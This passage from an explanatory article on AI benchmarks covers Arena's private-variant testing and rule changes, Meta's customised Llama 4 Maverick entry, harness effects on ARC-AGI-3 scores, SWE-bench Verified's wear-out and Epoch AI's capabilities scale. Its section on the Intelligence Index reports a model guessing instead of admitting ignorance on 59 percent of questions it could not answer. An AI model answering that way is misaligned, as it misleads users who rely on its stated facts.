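If the variants really differ, testing many of them helps a company find a better model, and Arena considers that a good thing. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Cohere's larger model is probably more than noise. It then matters whether a model that Arena's voters prefer is also better at other things. To find out, Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but brought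 little benefit on other tasks.

Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about the main leaderboard, but it suggests that companies can learn to please Arena's voters without making their models much better in general. Access to Arena's data matters for the same reason, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of it and Google 19.2 percent.

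One disagreement is mostly over what counts as an open model. Arena said the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8 percent when it was 40.9 percent. But the published paper gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 percent for models whose weights anyone can download. The total, 38.6 percent, is close to Arena's figure.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could test models privately. Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. But it also promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants. Smaller laboratories could easily have missed this option because the rules did not spell it out.

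### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

In April 2025, Meta entered a model named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", customised to appeal to human voters, in Arena's rankings and released a different version to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena then added the public version to the leaderboard and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles.

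If a developer tests several equally good variants of a model and picks the one that scores highest, luck adds a few points to the rating. With Maverick, readers could not even assume that the rated model was the one they could download. TOP500 entries have a similar weakness, because outsiders can't confirm that a machine still exists in the form that was tested.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company that wants a leaderboard score before its model's official release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. In April 2026 the rules included a sentence letting providers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, for public models under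 test. The later version omits that sentence.

Arena has adopted some of what Singh and colleagues recommended. Since July 2025 it has given more weight to battles between models that appear less often, and it now keeps a public list of retired models. In September 2025 it began labeling scores "preliminary" if they include votes from before a model's release, and removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns.

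Arena has not adopted the two recommendations that would limit selection most. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants at, for instance, three at a time. Companies can still test as many variants as Arena has room for, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. Leaderboard readers therefore don't know whether a new model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

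### One model, two scores

A score also depends on the software around the model, known as a harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. The effect is especially large on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules a model has to work out for itself.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent for $26,000 with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent for $19,000 with an adapted harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI quotes the higher figure and says that the model "saturates" the test.

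The gap has narrowed only a little. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), quotes ARC Prize's results from that month, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapted harness and 70.3 percent with the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard harness. OpenAI can therefore cite a perfect score even though Anthropic's model did better when both used the standard harness.

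OpenAI reasonably objected to those conditions. In July 2026, it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. With OpenAI's software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official software.

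A customer who uses these settings will care more about the adapted score, because it measures the product as sold. The standard score is better for comparing models, although a plain harness can handicap some models more than others.

Linpack has used both approaches, in the fixed program for 100 equations and in HPL, which allows rewritten solvers. ARC Prize publishes both results, much as HPC Challenge requires an unchanged run before an optimised one. Publishing both seems right, but anyone who includes ARC-AGI-3 in an index still has to choose which result to use.

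### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified is an example of a good test losing its value. Models have to fix 500 problems in the code of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, and it became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro.

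The top score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the set. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 of the full set of 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If a model could never pass those honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the leading model was already within three points of it.

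Models had also seen some of the problems and their solutions in training, so a higher score could reflect better memory instead of better programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed".

HPL doesn't become too easy as machines improve, because faster machines are given larger problems and the score has no upper limit. A test for AI models usually has a fixed set of questions that experts wrote and checked by hand. Once models can answer nearly all of them, the scores no longer separate the best models, and harder questions take time and money to write.

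Artificial Analysis deals with this by replacing tests. When it adopted the second version of CritPt, a physics test, it used only 40 of the 70 problems, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. No test from the January 2026 index remains in its original form. These changes keep the index useful for choosing a current model, but Claude Opus 5's leading score of 63 in August can't be directly compared with a score from November. The TOP500 has instead kept the same test since 1993.

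Arena avoids the problem of old questions because visitors keep bringing new ones, and its ratings have no upper limit. However, it has no correct answers to check responses against. No AI index yet combines three properties of HPL: the problem can be any size, checking the answer takes little computation, and the score keeps its meaning for decades.

### What the total leaves out

Two models with the same total score can have very different strengths. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka breaks down the Intelligence Index score of Mistral Large 4, a French model with a total of 26.0. It scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. Its best score is about three times its worst, so the total doesn't show how well it performs in any one category.

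The index can also rank a model highly despite a serious fault. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in November 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). Yet at its maximum effort setting, it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know on 59 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer correctly. If a model gets 1,800 of the 3,000 questions right, for example, a rate of 59 percent means 708 wrong answers among the remaining 1,200.

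Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a guessing rate of 4 percent in October, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Avoiding guesses counts for 5 percent of the index, so the difference between a rate of 59 percent and one of 4 percent is worth 2.75 points. A model could make up that difference by scoring about 9 percentage points higher on both Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode. Someone who wants reliable facts should therefore look at the guessing rate before the total.

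The gap between open and closed models also depends on the ability being measured. Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

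Part of this difference may come from timing, since Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared on Arena's leaderboards. Still, a government that wants to know when anyone will be able to download a dangerous hacking tool needs the cybersecurity figure, because the overall index could be off by several months.

### A common scale for trends

An index is more useful for following progress over years, because single tests cover too narrow a range of ability. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, while o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy language test. Neither test could show that the later model in each pair was better. A scale that links many overlapping tests can cover the whole period, much as Linpack can cover machines of very different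 speeds because the problem size, n, can be changed.

On their original scale, which differs from the ECI's, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ECI also lets readers compare how long companies have stayed ahead. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted little more than three months.

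Some evidence suggests that the scale captures more than the individual tests behind it. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Scores on the scale explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual tests with enough data.

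They admit that ability is not really a single number. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Such errors matter little when measuring progress over several years, but they matter a lot when comparing models ranked next to each other. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate.

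Forecasts need more caution than descriptions of the past. Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years and got a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even that wide range depends on progress continuing at the same rate.
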